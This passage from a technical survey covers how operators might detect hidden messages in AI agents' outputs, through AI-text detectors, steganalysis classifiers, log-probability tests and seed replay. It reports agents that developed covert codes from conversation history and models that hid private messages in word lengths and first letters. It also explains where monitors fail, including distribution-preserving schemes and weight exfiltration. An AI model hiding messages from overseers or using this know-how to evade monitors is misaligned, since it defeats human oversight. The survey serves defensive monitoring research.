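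Some of the differences between the models are easy to see. In a sample of 40 rewrites from each model, GPT-5 used more em dashes than the original abstract in 13 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 rewrites, while GPT-5 did so in 7.

An operator can measure the distance as soon as a new model is available, without training a detector. But the distance is symmetric, so Nakajima and Mizuno had to compare it with the average of the two detection rates for each pair.

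Other studies suggest that a detector's performance on a new model depends on whether its training data resembles that model's text. In *M4* (2023), a detector trained on ChatGPT text from March 2023 still worked on text from that September. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors did slightly better on newer models, probably because their training data contained more text from similar models.

Detectors that rely on perplexity may be less affected by small model updates. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports results for four models from EvoBench, a collection of texts from successive versions of language models. Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, had an average AUROC of 0.84 on GPT-4o, which changed by at most 0.03 between versions, while a RoBERTa detector's AUROC on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed by as much as 0.55. However, an AUROC of 0.84 is mediocre, and AUROC can stay stable even when all the scores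 shift.

Commercial detectors can have the same problem. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS has used to screen submissions. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. An institution that checked only for false alarms would not have noticed these misses.

### Changing the prompt or the task

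In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) used six ways of prompting, seven models and four types of text (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions), varying one factor at a time. Detectors were nearly perfect when the training and test conditions matched.

Most prompt changes lowered accuracy only slightly. The exception was a prompt containing three human-written examples, which lowered accuracy to between 80% and 89% when it was used in training or testing but not both. Because the examples are earlier text that the model continues from, this is also the experiment's closest test of changing the conversation history. An agent's history can be hundreds of times longer, so its effect might be larger, but this is a guess.

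The type of text mattered most. Detectors trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing gives 50%. Changing the type of text replaces both the human and the machine texts, so it resembles the hidden-message problem more closely than changing the model does. Xia and colleagues tested 80 features of grammar and style as possible explanations. Abstracts contain more passive verbs, for example, but no single feature remained significant after they corrected for testing so many.

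Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found much the same with a wider range of detectors. Fine-tuned classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on the kind of text they were trained on but did worse on another kind, and no detector was reliable across both models and subjects. The detector that does best on familiar text may not do best on unfamiliar text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), tree-based classifiers had the highest accuracy on the corpus they were trained on, but simpler linear classifiers kept their accuracy more consistently on other text.

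The wording of a request can also make a source harder for every detector or, in the terms used for images, raise its intrinsic difficulty. In a smaller version of their experiment, with 500 abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno compared three prompts. Matched detectors caught a median of 97% of the rewrites when the prompt had the model reduce the abstract to bullet points and then expand them, 88% when it asked for academic language, and 76% when it asked for better clarity and coherence. The last two prompts probably leave more of the human wording in place.

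### Changing the sampling settings

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, kept the model fixed and changed only the sampling settings. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts from *RAID* under 37 settings. The table gives some of the results. "Varied stretch" is the average number of words before repetition brings the share of distinct words below 72%, so a higher number means more varied wording.

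| Setting | Varied stretch | Perplexity | AUROC of Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 95 | 14 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 11 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 612 | 0.020 |
| Top-p 0.3 | 24 | 3.3 | 0.994 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 0.973 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 108 | 0.071 |

An AUROC of 0.02 is much worse than chance. Binoculars relies on machine text being more predictable than human writing, but at a temperature of 1.1 it was far less predictable, so the detector ranked nearly every pair of human and machine texts in the wrong order. The two groups are still well separated, so a second alarm for text that is too surprising would fix this. Fast-DetectGPT had a worse problem with the repetition penalty of 1.05. Its AUROC was 0.44 because the scores of human and machine texts overlapped almost completely, so no threshold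 can separate them.

The collapse at 1.1 overstates the practical danger, because the model's output at high temperatures was often nonsense that any reader would notice. The results for trained detectors give a better idea of what an ordinary change of settings does. These are the accuracies of RoBERTa detectors, averaged over the settings in each group:

| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature above 1 | Top-p | Repetition penalty |
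|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 94% | 68% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 57% | 96% |

A detector trained on text generated at low temperatures scores 17 points lower at a temperature of 1 than a detector trained at that temperature. In the opposite direction, the loss is 7 points. The difference between the two directions is larger at high temperatures. A detector trained above 1 loses 35 points at a temperature of 1, while one trained at 1 loses nothing at higher temperatures. Low temperatures and top-p produce nearly the same source, presumably because both suppress unlikely words.

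Dugan and colleagues had already found in *RAID* that detectors did better when the model always chose its most likely token than when it sampled at random, and that a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowered detection by up to 38 points. Results differed most when both the model and the settings changed. On news articles, the detector Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote without random sampling, but only 0.1% of the texts that Mistral wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty.

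A detector trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each one. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from another collection, its accuracy fell to 72% on average. If the test contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, and the detector still recognised the machine ones, it must have flagged about half of the new human articles. This is the closest equivalent to source mismatch in images, because the change is in the innocent texts. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports a similar effect over time. Detectors trained on human writing from 2010 or earlier wrongly flagged more human writing from later years.

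### Editing the text afterwards

Editing is the last step, and its effect depends on the detector. When Dugan and colleagues replaced some words with synonyms, the share of machine texts caught by Binoculars fell from 80% to 44%, while the share caught by the RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 rose from 57% to 79%. The synonyms came from BERT, a model of about the same age as GPT-2, so the edit probably made the texts more like the detector's training data. When a language model does the editing, it adds its own patterns to the text.

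Detection doesn't get steadily easier or harder as a text is repeatedly edited. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) followed essays through successive AI revisions, and in one set of results, one more revision raised the share of AI sentences that detectors missed from 38% to 59%. Lowering the detection threshold is not a real remedy because it accepts weaker evidence without restoring the evidence lost when human and machine writing are mixed, as *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) argues from tests on Chinese texts.

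Agents' messages also go through this step when software shortens, reformats or summarises them in transit. These edits may destroy a hidden message, as the wartime censor's did, but they also change the innocent texts that a detector needs for comparison.

### A much weaker signal

Telling human from machine text is easier than finding a hidden message. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, a typical matched detector judged one abstract at a time and caught 99.9% of the rewrites at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 5.4 standard deviations apart. The earlier worked example of a hidden message assumed a gap of 1 standard deviation, and a careful sender may leave a smaller one.

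The same calculation for Muse-Glimmer gives a gap of about 4.3 for the matched detector and 0.6 for the one trained on earlier versions. A new model can therefore almost eliminate a signal several times as strong as the one in the worked example, so designers of hidden-message detectors can't count on a strong signal to make up for a change of source. This doesn't prove that their detectors do worse, because they measure other things, some of which a new model might not change.

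Yan and colleagues name several distribution-preserving schemes, including iMEC, Discop, SparSamp and RRC. Even a matched detector, which compares the text with the model's ordinary output, does no better than chance against these schemes, so the regret can't be positive. A change of model can still cause false alarms.

### What carries over from cameras

Text sources resemble image sources in that losses are often asymmetric, as the temperature results show, and there are too many sources to list. Mallet and colleagues call the number of possible image sources intractable. For text, 37 settings of one small language model produced widely different results without any change to the prompt.

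Late steps matter for text as well, since sampling settings alone can ruin a detector. But the ranking from images, in which later steps generally do more damage, does not fully hold for text. Subject matter has a fairly small effect on image detectors, whereas changing the type of text caused the largest loss in Xia and colleagues' experiment. Quantisation is harder to rank because none of these experiments isolates it. It probably has a small effect on a single message, but pooling many messages would magnify any consistent difference.

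The biggest difference from images is how much the warden can know about the source. Mallet and colleagues point out that the mismatch disappears if the warden knows the source and trains on it, but with images this would normally require the sender's cooperation. A company that runs its own agents chooses the model, prompt and settings, and can record them. Sometimes it has less to record. The GPT-5 models in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, for example, accepted only the default temperature of 1. The company has less control when messages come from another organisation's agents, or when a provider runs the model and doesn't disclose every change.

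An operator can also produce as many covers as it is willing to pay for, by giving a model the same prompt and conversation history a thousand times and collecting the replies. Photographs can't be repeated with this much control. Reusing the history is risky, however, because two agents may have agreed on a code earlier in the conversation. The replies may then contain hidden messages too, and the operator would be comparing stego texts with other stego texts.

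## Text classifiers trained on one model and tested on another

An operator who has collected innocent text can use it to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. Most text steganalysers are classifiers. Their designers gather thousands of covers and thousands of stego texts, label them, and adjust the program to match the labels as often as possible. The program can then score new texts. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) describes the usual case, in which the warden has only labelled texts to learn from and lacks the language model that the sender used.

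### From small networks to large language models

Researchers trained the early neural detectors from scratch. A convolutional network examines short runs of words and can pick up odd phrases. A recurrent network processes the words in order and learns which words tend to follow others. Later designs started from BERT, which had already learned much about English from other text, and used the labelled examples only to adapt it to the task.

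Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, used much larger models. They took Llama-7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, kept those fixed and trained about 4 million additional ones. Each training example contained a sentence, the question of whether it was steganographic, and the correct answer. Before this training, Llama did little better than guessing.

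The covers were human-written sentences from collections of film reviews, news and tweets. Copies of GPT-2, one trained on each collection, generated the stego texts using three hiding methods. Arithmetic coding turns the payload into word choices that closely follow the model's probabilities. Huffman coding gives more likely tokens shorter codes, which distorts the probabilities more. Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) sorts the possible tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability and uses the payload to select a group.

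Half of the test texts were covers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On film reviews with arithmetic coding, the Llama detector was 89% accurate, compared with 74% for the best of the older detectors trained on the same texts. Accuracy was higher on longer sentences, rising from below 80% on those of fewer than 10 tokens to 100% on those of more than 70.

Bai and colleagues concluded that their detectors rely on how fluent and sensible a text is, and that short, very fluent stego texts are the most likely to go undetected. This is worrying because newer models write more fluently. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, built a successor that attaches a simple scoring layer to Llama 2 instead of having it answer a question. It was 96.8% accurate on stego texts from an older generator but only 67.9% accurate on those from LLsM, a scheme that uses a large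 language model fine-tuned on GPT-4's writing.

The detector was matched in both cases, so the difference reflects intrinsic difficulty, not regret. The better model explains only part of it, since the older texts carried 5 bits per word and the LLsM texts only 1 or 2.

### Recognising the machine instead of the message

In the usual test, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the covers are sentences from an existing collection, and a language model produces the stego texts by continuing the openings of those sentences. The stego texts therefore differ from the covers both in carrying a message and in being written by a machine, and a classifier will learn whichever difference is easier to find.

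*Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) found that GPT-2's stego texts were "excessively easy" to tell from real news articles, presumably because GPT-2 was trained on web pages. To make the test fairer, the researchers switched to cover texts from the web.

One of Bai and colleagues' own results suggests the problem is serious. They tested a Llama detector on film reviews that carried messages hidden with Discop, a distribution-preserving scheme. The detector caught 76% of the stego texts and flagged 5% of the covers, for an accuracy of 85%. But if Discop works as designed, there is no embedding shift to find, so the detector must have been distinguishing machine from human writing. It would then also flag about 76% of the same model's reviews that carry no hidden message.

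A detector that only tells human text from machine text would be useless on agent traffic, where a model also writes the innocent messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) makes the general point that a detector's success at telling people from machines does not establish that it can tell a model's encoded output from its ordinary output. Most accuracy figures for text steganalysers come from tests with human-written covers, so they may be weak evidence of how well an operator could monitor agents, even if the model stays the same.

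### What happens when the texts come from another collection

Researchers call a change of topic, style or generator "domain mismatch". *Adaptive Domain-Invariant Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Linguistic Steganalysis* (2024) describes the resulting performance loss as significant and proposes a method, SANet, to reduce it. Three other studies give a better idea of the size of the loss.

In the first test, Bai and colleagues trained Llama as a general detector on film reviews with arithmetic coding and tweets with Huffman coding, then tested it on news, which was not in the detector's training data. They also trained other Llama detectors on news, so these can serve as the matched comparison.

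In *REED*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on each of three collections and tested it on the other two, using five hiding methods. Humans had again written the cover texts. The paper focuses mainly on a way to correct the mismatch, but it also reports results for BERT without correction.

The third study comes closer to the situation of agents. In *Domain Adaptational Steganographic Text Detection Using Few-Shot Adversary-Refinement Framework*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024) generated their covers with the same systems as their stego texts, by setting the payload to zero. Their detector saw five labelled examples from each of three groups, which differed in hiding method or payload, and then had to sort texts into those groups, a task where guessing would give 33% accuracy.

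| Study | Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Mismatched accuracy | Accuracy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Llama, arithmetic coding | films and tweets | news | 81.0% | 87.6%, trained on news |
| Bai and colleagues | Llama, Huffman coding | films and tweets | news | 77.3% | 90.0%, trained on news |
| Bai and colleagues | Llama, ADG | films and tweets | news | 81.7% | 88.5%, trained on news |
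| Zhang and colleagues | three groups, five examples each | films | tweets | 62.0% | 77.8%, tested on films |
| Zhang and colleagues | three groups, five examples each | films | news | 69.2% | 77.8%, tested on films |
| Lei and colleagues | BERT, average of 30 tests | one collection | another | 70.7% | none |

When a test contains equal numbers of covers and stego texts, regret is the difference in accuracy between a matched and a mismatched detector. It is 6.6 percentage points for arithmetic coding, 12.7 for Huffman coding and 6.8 for ADG. These losses are moderate compared with the worst results for image detectors. The other two studies don't allow the same calculation. Zhang and colleagues compare the detector's results on tweets with its results on the collection it was trained on, and tweets may be harder for any detector.

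Zhang and colleagues also tested four older methods, whose accuracy fell less or even rose. One of them scored 64% on film reviews and 68% on news. A detector that starts with low accuracy can't fall much further, so a small drop doesn't by itself show that a detector is robust. The datasets had only 1,120 texts each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Nearly all of the regret in Bai and colleagues' test came from missed stego texts. The general detector missed between 24% and 33% of them, compared with about 10% for the matched detectors. It flagged 12% of the news covers, within the 10% to 14% range for the detectors trained on news. Because the detector outputs only yes or no, these results don't show whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed texts.

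Some complete failures don't show in the averages. These are the accuracies of the uncorrected BERT detectors in Lei and colleagues' experiment, with the training collection named first. Meteor and iMEC are further hiding methods with stronger security guarantees, and iMEC is distribution-preserving.

| Hiding method | Tweets to films | Tweets to news | News to films | News to tweets | Films to tweets | Films to news |
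|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 79% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 83% |
| Huffman coding | 78% | 64% | 74% | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| ADG | 68% | 66% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Meteor | 74% | 75% | 79% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| iMEC | 56% | 61% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 73% |

With arithmetic coding, a detector trained on film reviews was 83% accurate on news, while one trained on news was no better than chance on film reviews. Image detectors show the same kind of asymmetry. With Huffman coding, however, the text detector trained on news did slightly better on film reviews than the one trained on film reviews did on news. An operator therefore needs to know the hiding method to work out in advance which collection is safer to train on.

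The scores of the detector that fell to chance imply that it flagged only about 13% of the stego texts and 13% of the covers, so it missed about 87% of the messages. The detector trained on news and tested on tweets flagged about 16% of the stego texts and 6% of the covers.

It isn't clear what these detectors had learned. Sentence length is one possible false clue. In news, stego texts made with arithmetic coding averaged 15 words against 19 for the covers, while in tweets they averaged 11 against 8. But a rule based only on length would have flagged most tweets, so it doesn't explain the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, point to style more generally, which a detector can mistake for evidence even though it doesn't carry over to new texts.

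Lei and colleagues also ran SANet on their data. Unlike BERT, it had access to unlabelled texts from the new collection, but it still averaged only 69.3%. The two detectors differ in design, so this doesn't show that adaptation is useless, but one serious attempt at it clearly did not remove the mismatch.

All these payloads are large. Lei and colleagues' stego texts carried between 2.5 and 5.4 bits per word, while the agents in Dineen and colleagues' game needed to send only two bits per message. Spreading two bits over a whole message leaves a much weaker statistical trace, if it leaves any.

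### Whether large-model detectors are independent of domain

Bai and colleagues credit their detectors with a "domain-agnostic ability", meaning that they work on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Their main evidence is that the general Llama detector usually did better on an unfamiliar collection than older detectors that had trained on that very collection. On news with arithmetic coding, for example, it scored 81% and the best older detector 71%. (With Huffman coding it lost, by 77% to 79%.)

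This shows that Llama is a better detector, but not that its performance is independent of domain, since a strong detector can lose 10 points and still beat a weak one. The regret of 7 to 13 points is a better measure of domain dependence, and it means Llama would have done noticeably better with news in its training data.

The false-alarm rate varied even more. The general detector flagged 3.3% of the covers in Aclimdb, another collection of film reviews, and 22.5% of those in a collection called Commonsense, neither of which it had trained on. The Aclimdb rate is probably low because the collection resembles the training data. There was no matched Llama detector for Commonsense, so it is unclear how much of the 22.5% comes from mismatch and how much from the difficulty of the texts. The general detector also flagged 21.7% of tweet covers, even though it had trained on tweets, and the detectors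 trained only on tweets did no better. Whatever the cause, a sevenfold variation in the rate is a problem for an operator with a fixed budget for investigating alarms.

Changing the hiding method reduced performance less. Bai and colleagues report that Llama's performance barely fell between arithmetic coding and ADG but fell considerably between collections. The Discop result suggests that this was because GPT-2 generated the stego texts for both methods and the detector had learned to recognise GPT-2, rather than something common to all hidden messages.

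If that explanation is right, these detectors could fail on a new model's text in the same way that the AI-text detectors in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment failed on GPT-5's. They would flag innocent messages from the old model and miss stego texts from the new one.

### A new model can change the hidden signal

The difficulty described so far arises because covers differ from one source to another. The trace a message leaves can also differ between sources, even when the sender uses the same method.

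In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens. Huffman coding assigns them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, with the shortest code for the most likely token. With an encrypted payload, the first token therefore appears half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth of the time each. The codes happen to be the same at all three temperatures in the example, so changing the temperature changes the covers but not the stego text.

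| | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stego text at any of the three temperatures | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Cover at temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Cover at temperature 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Cover at temperature 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A detector trained at a temperature of 0.5 would learn that a hidden message makes the agent look up fewer orders, since the share falls from 87% to 50%. At a temperature of 2, the effect is reversed and much weaker, with a hidden message making the agent look up slightly more orders. The shift hypothesis, which image researchers often rely on, fails here when only the temperature changes.

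Language models that hide messages by following instructions can differ even more, because each has to work out how to carry the instructions out. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same tasks, such as writing travel advice, along with a short private message and one of six rules for encoding it. Each model wrote 2,400 texts. One rule required 8-bit binary but didn't specify how the zeros and ones should appear in the text.

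Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the message from 331 of the 400 texts it had written under this rule, although none of them contained visible zeros and ones. The researchers found that many of the texts used word lengths. A word with an even number of letters stood for 0 and one with an odd number for 1. For example, words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the ASCII code for "s". Other texts used the first letters of words, with A to M for one digit and N to Z for the other.

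Tailor and colleagues then searched every text for six patterns of this sort that the rules hadn't prescribed. They found the private message this way in 28.1% of Gemini's texts, 1.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's. As a check, they searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none, so the matches are very unlikely to be coincidences.

These percentages measure the share of texts with particular patterns, not how often each model managed to hide a message or how often a monitor would notice. The researchers found some of the patterns by reading the texts, so the other two models may have used patterns that nobody has looked for.

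In the standard 8-bit code, every lowercase letter begins with 011, so a detector built on Gemini's texts could learn to look for a word with an even number of letters followed by two with an odd number, repeated every eight words. It would find almost nothing in texts from the other models. Of the 158 texts that used word lengths in this way, Gemini wrote 153, GPT-5.4-mini wrote five, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote none. A change of source model therefore amounts to a change of hiding method as well.

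The same experiment also shows that training data can be mislabelled when a model fails to follow the hiding rule. One rule required the first letters of every other sentence to spell out the message. Gemini followed it completely in 338 of 400 texts, Claude in 262 and GPT-5.4-mini in only 17, mostly because its answers had too few sentences. An operator might collect stego texts from a new model by telling it to hide messages and labelling everything it writes as stego. With GPT-5.4-mini and this rule, most of those texts would contain a broken message or none, so a classifier would be trained on wrong labels.

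How many messages are recovered also depends on which model reads the texts. When all three models tried to read the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. An operator who tests for hidden messages by asking a second model to decode them could easily pick a model that can't read the code.

Models can also pass on information that nobody encoded. In research on subliminal learning, published in *Nature* in 2026, a model with a particular trait generated data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the data picked up the trait. This happened mainly when the two models shared the same base. It isn't steganography in the strict sense, because no sender is encoding a message, but it suggests that some patterns in a model's output affect only closely related models. A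 detector built on an unrelated model might still detect these patterns, because a classifier can learn to recognise something without being influenced by it.

### What a direct test across models would require

None of these studies trains a detector on one language model's stego texts and tests it on another's while keeping everything else the same, and none varies only the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that detection gets much worse when the language model or the sampling strategy changes, but their own experiments change the collection.

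Their design still comes closest. They trained a separate set of generators on each collection and used them to produce the covers, so moving a detector from film reviews to tweets changed both the generator and the subject. Lei and colleagues also used separate generators for each collection, with small recurrent networks for three of the hiding methods and fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 for the other two. The losses in both studies therefore mix the effects of generator and subject, which cannot be separated afterwards.

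A direct test would give two current models the same prompts and use their ordinary answers as covers. It would hide messages in further answers using one method and one payload, train a detector on each model, and test both detectors on both models. This would produce a table of four errors like the one Mallet and colleagues use to define regret. Repeating the test with one model at two temperatures would isolate the effect of the sampling settings. A distribution-preserving scheme would also be a useful control, since a detector that scores above chance on it has learned something other than the message.

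## Tests that use the source model's own probabilities

A classifier has to learn from examples what innocent text looks like. An operator who runs the model that wrote the text can instead calculate how likely each token would be in innocent text, because the model gives a probability for every possible token at each step. Image analysts can't calculate how likely a camera was to produce a particular photograph, because that also depends on the scene in front of the lens.

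### Scoring a message

The operator needs a log of everything the model read before it wrote the message, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any reasoning the model wrote for itself. The operator then feeds the log and the message to the same model, with the same temperature and top-p. In a single pass, without generating any text, the model computes the token probabilities at every position in the message, and the operator reads off the probability of the token that appears there. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such a pass is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the text.

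The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole message. A low total isn't suspicious in itself, because some messages are hard to predict. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give the example of random numbers, which are less predictable than consecutive ones even if the model generated both honestly. So the operator also calculates the total that honest sampling would give on average at the same positions, and how much that total would vary:

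z = (L − μ) / σ

L = Σ_t log p_t(x_t)

μ = Σ_t μ_t, where μ_t = Σ_i p_t(i) log p_t(i)

σ² = Σ_t [ Σ_i p_t(i) (log p_t(i))² − μ_t² ]

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_t(i) is the probability of token i at that position. The formula comes from *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used it to tell machine text from human writing. Its default method estimated μ and σ by drawing 10,000 alternative tokens at each position, but the paper also showed how to calculate both exactly from the same single pass. *When Less is More* (2026) uses a simpler version that leaves out σ and divides the gap by the number of tokens. This version gives the size of the gap but doesn't show whether chance could explain it.

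Suppose Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support agent from earlier faces the same choice 80 times at a temperature of 1. The last row shows the counts that hiding a message with Huffman coding would produce.

| | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Log-probability | −0.451 | −1.601 | −1.951 | −3.951 |
| Average honest count | 51.0 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
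| Count with a hidden message | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

An honest choice has an average log-probability of −0.964, with a standard deviation of 0.748. For 80 choices, μ is therefore −77.1 and σ is 6.7. The counts in the last row give a total of −109.1, so z is −4.8, far lower than honest sampling is likely to produce. Most of the gap comes from the ten denied requests.

Honest text should have an average z of about 0, whatever the model and the subject. Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human writing. Text sampled from the distribution in the formula can't average 3, so either the sampling settings or the scoring model in their tests must have differed from those in the formula. This mismatch didn't matter for recognising machine text, but an operator looking for hidden messages would see a large deviation in every honest text.

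### Which messages leave a gap

The z-score compares a message's words with the model's own probabilities, so it detects interference with how the words are chosen from those probabilities. In the example, a program overrode the random draw. Rinberg and colleagues address this kind of tampering, in which an intruder who controls a server hides a copy of the model's weights in its ordinary replies, a little at a time. They say their method offers no defence if the model gives away its weights as intended behaviour.

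This is a severe limitation for AI agents, because an agent can send a coded message without any tampering. In Dineen and colleagues' game, the code used by the GPT-5.6 Sol agents developed from the conversation history. Running Sol again on that history should produce the same preference for the coded words, so the expected z-score is about 0. The same is true of the texts in which Gemini encoded a message in word lengths, if the log includes the instruction to encode it.

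The probabilities might still be useful if the operator changes the log before scoring. The confidential fact in the game had four possible values, so an operator could score each message four times, once with each value in the prompt. If a message has a log-probability of −60.0 with the true value and −64.6 with each of the others, it is about 100 times as likely with the true value. Anyone who can predict the sender well enough could then infer the fact from the message without knowing the code. None of these studies tested this method, however. The operator would have to know which fact to vary and generate new reasoning for each value, since the original reasoning may mention the fact.

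### Looking beyond the total

The total log-probability also misses some kinds of tampering. If "can" and "is able" are equally likely, a sender who always picks "can" leaves it unchanged. A more thorough test uses each token's position in the distribution. The operator divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities, and then picks a random point within the written token's segment. Honest sampling spreads these points evenly along the line, but tampering may bunch them up.

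In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) trained detectors on this measurement together with each token's log-probability, its rank and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. The detectors looked for messages hidden in comments on news articles using a deliberately crude version of arithmetic coding, with only 12 bits of precision. They detected these messages in all three model families tested (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), with an AUROC of up to 0.67. A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the text reached 0.52 for Gemma, 0.59 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, and the Gemma result was not significantly better than chance.

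An AUROC of 0.67 is low for one comment. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUROC means their averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and averaging the scores of 25 independent comments would raise the AUROC to about 0.99.

Another test counts very improbable tokens. Arithmetic coding divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With 12 bits, the range has only 4,096 steps, so the coder has to either leave out a token with a probability of one in a million or make it much too likely. To find such errors, the operator adds up the probabilities of all tokens below some threshold at every position. The total is the number of rare tokens that honest sampling should produce, and the operator compares it with the number in the text.

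Cao, Wang and Hu devised this test in 2026 to find missing rare tokens, and Fleshman applied it at three thresholds. In the table, a positive z-score means too few rare tokens and a negative one means too many.

| How the tokens were chosen | Below 1 in 65,536 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling, standard software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32 bits | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
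| Arithmetic coding, 16 bits | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12 bits | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The crude coders produced too many rare tokens, presumably because they rounded tiny probabilities up to a full step. The careful 32-bit version was borderline. Innocent text had the highest positive score, 6.4, which Fleshman traced to a rounding flaw in the standard sampling software that makes it pick extremely rare tokens too seldom. The model's probabilities therefore don't fully describe the cover source, and an operator who ignored the sampling software would accuse an honest agent.

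The test also needs a lot of text. In about 880,000 tokens, honest sampling should produce around 74 with probabilities below 1 in 17 million, and fewer than two below 1 in 4.3 billion. Even if none of the second group appeared, the z-score would be only 1.3. Where top-p sampling is used, honest text should contain no tokens from the tail, so the test can only count violations.

### Repeating the random draw

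Sampling software generates random numbers with a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. The Gumbel-Max method, a common way to choose a token, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest result. An operator who has recorded the seed can repeat this calculation to find the one correct token at each position, instead of a range of plausible ones.

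Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this principle. They pass the finished text through the model, recreate the random numbers and compare each token with the one the seed prescribes. If the two differ, they measure how far the written token fell short of the prescribed one. A small gap could easily come from rounding error, but a large one needs another explanation. They average the results over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

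This test can in principle expose tampering that leaves every probability intact. Comparing the output with the model's probabilities cannot detect a distribution-preserving scheme, but such a scheme selects tokens using the payload instead of the recorded seed. Unless the sender controls the seed, many of those tokens will differ from the ones the seed would have produced. Like the z-score, however, the test will miss an agent whose own model gives the coded words high probability.

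Other verification methods compare the model's internal values with those from a trusted run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these methods can't show how the words were chosen. A dishonest provider could write any text, pass it through the correct model and submit the resulting values.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company hosting a model repeat the token draws on a separate, trusted server. In their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, a tampered server could then leak less than 0.5% of the information it could otherwise have hidden, which slowed a theft by a factor of more than 200. They classified individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but did not settle how an operator should combine the results.

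*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, this flagged at least 98% of the innocent streams of 250 responses and missed every stream from a tampered server that didn't have the seed. The paper's own monitor, which gathers evidence across whole responses, caught all of these tampered streams after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and flagged no innocent ones.

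The monitor had more trouble catching a server that knew the seed. The researchers tested three rates of hidden information, and on Qwen3-32B the monitor caught every stream at the two higher rates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none at any rate, because that model's normal rounding errors were large enough to hide the tampering.

### How exact the match must be

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Different types of GPU, the chips that run these models, add in different orders. A single GPU also changes the order when it processes more requests at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

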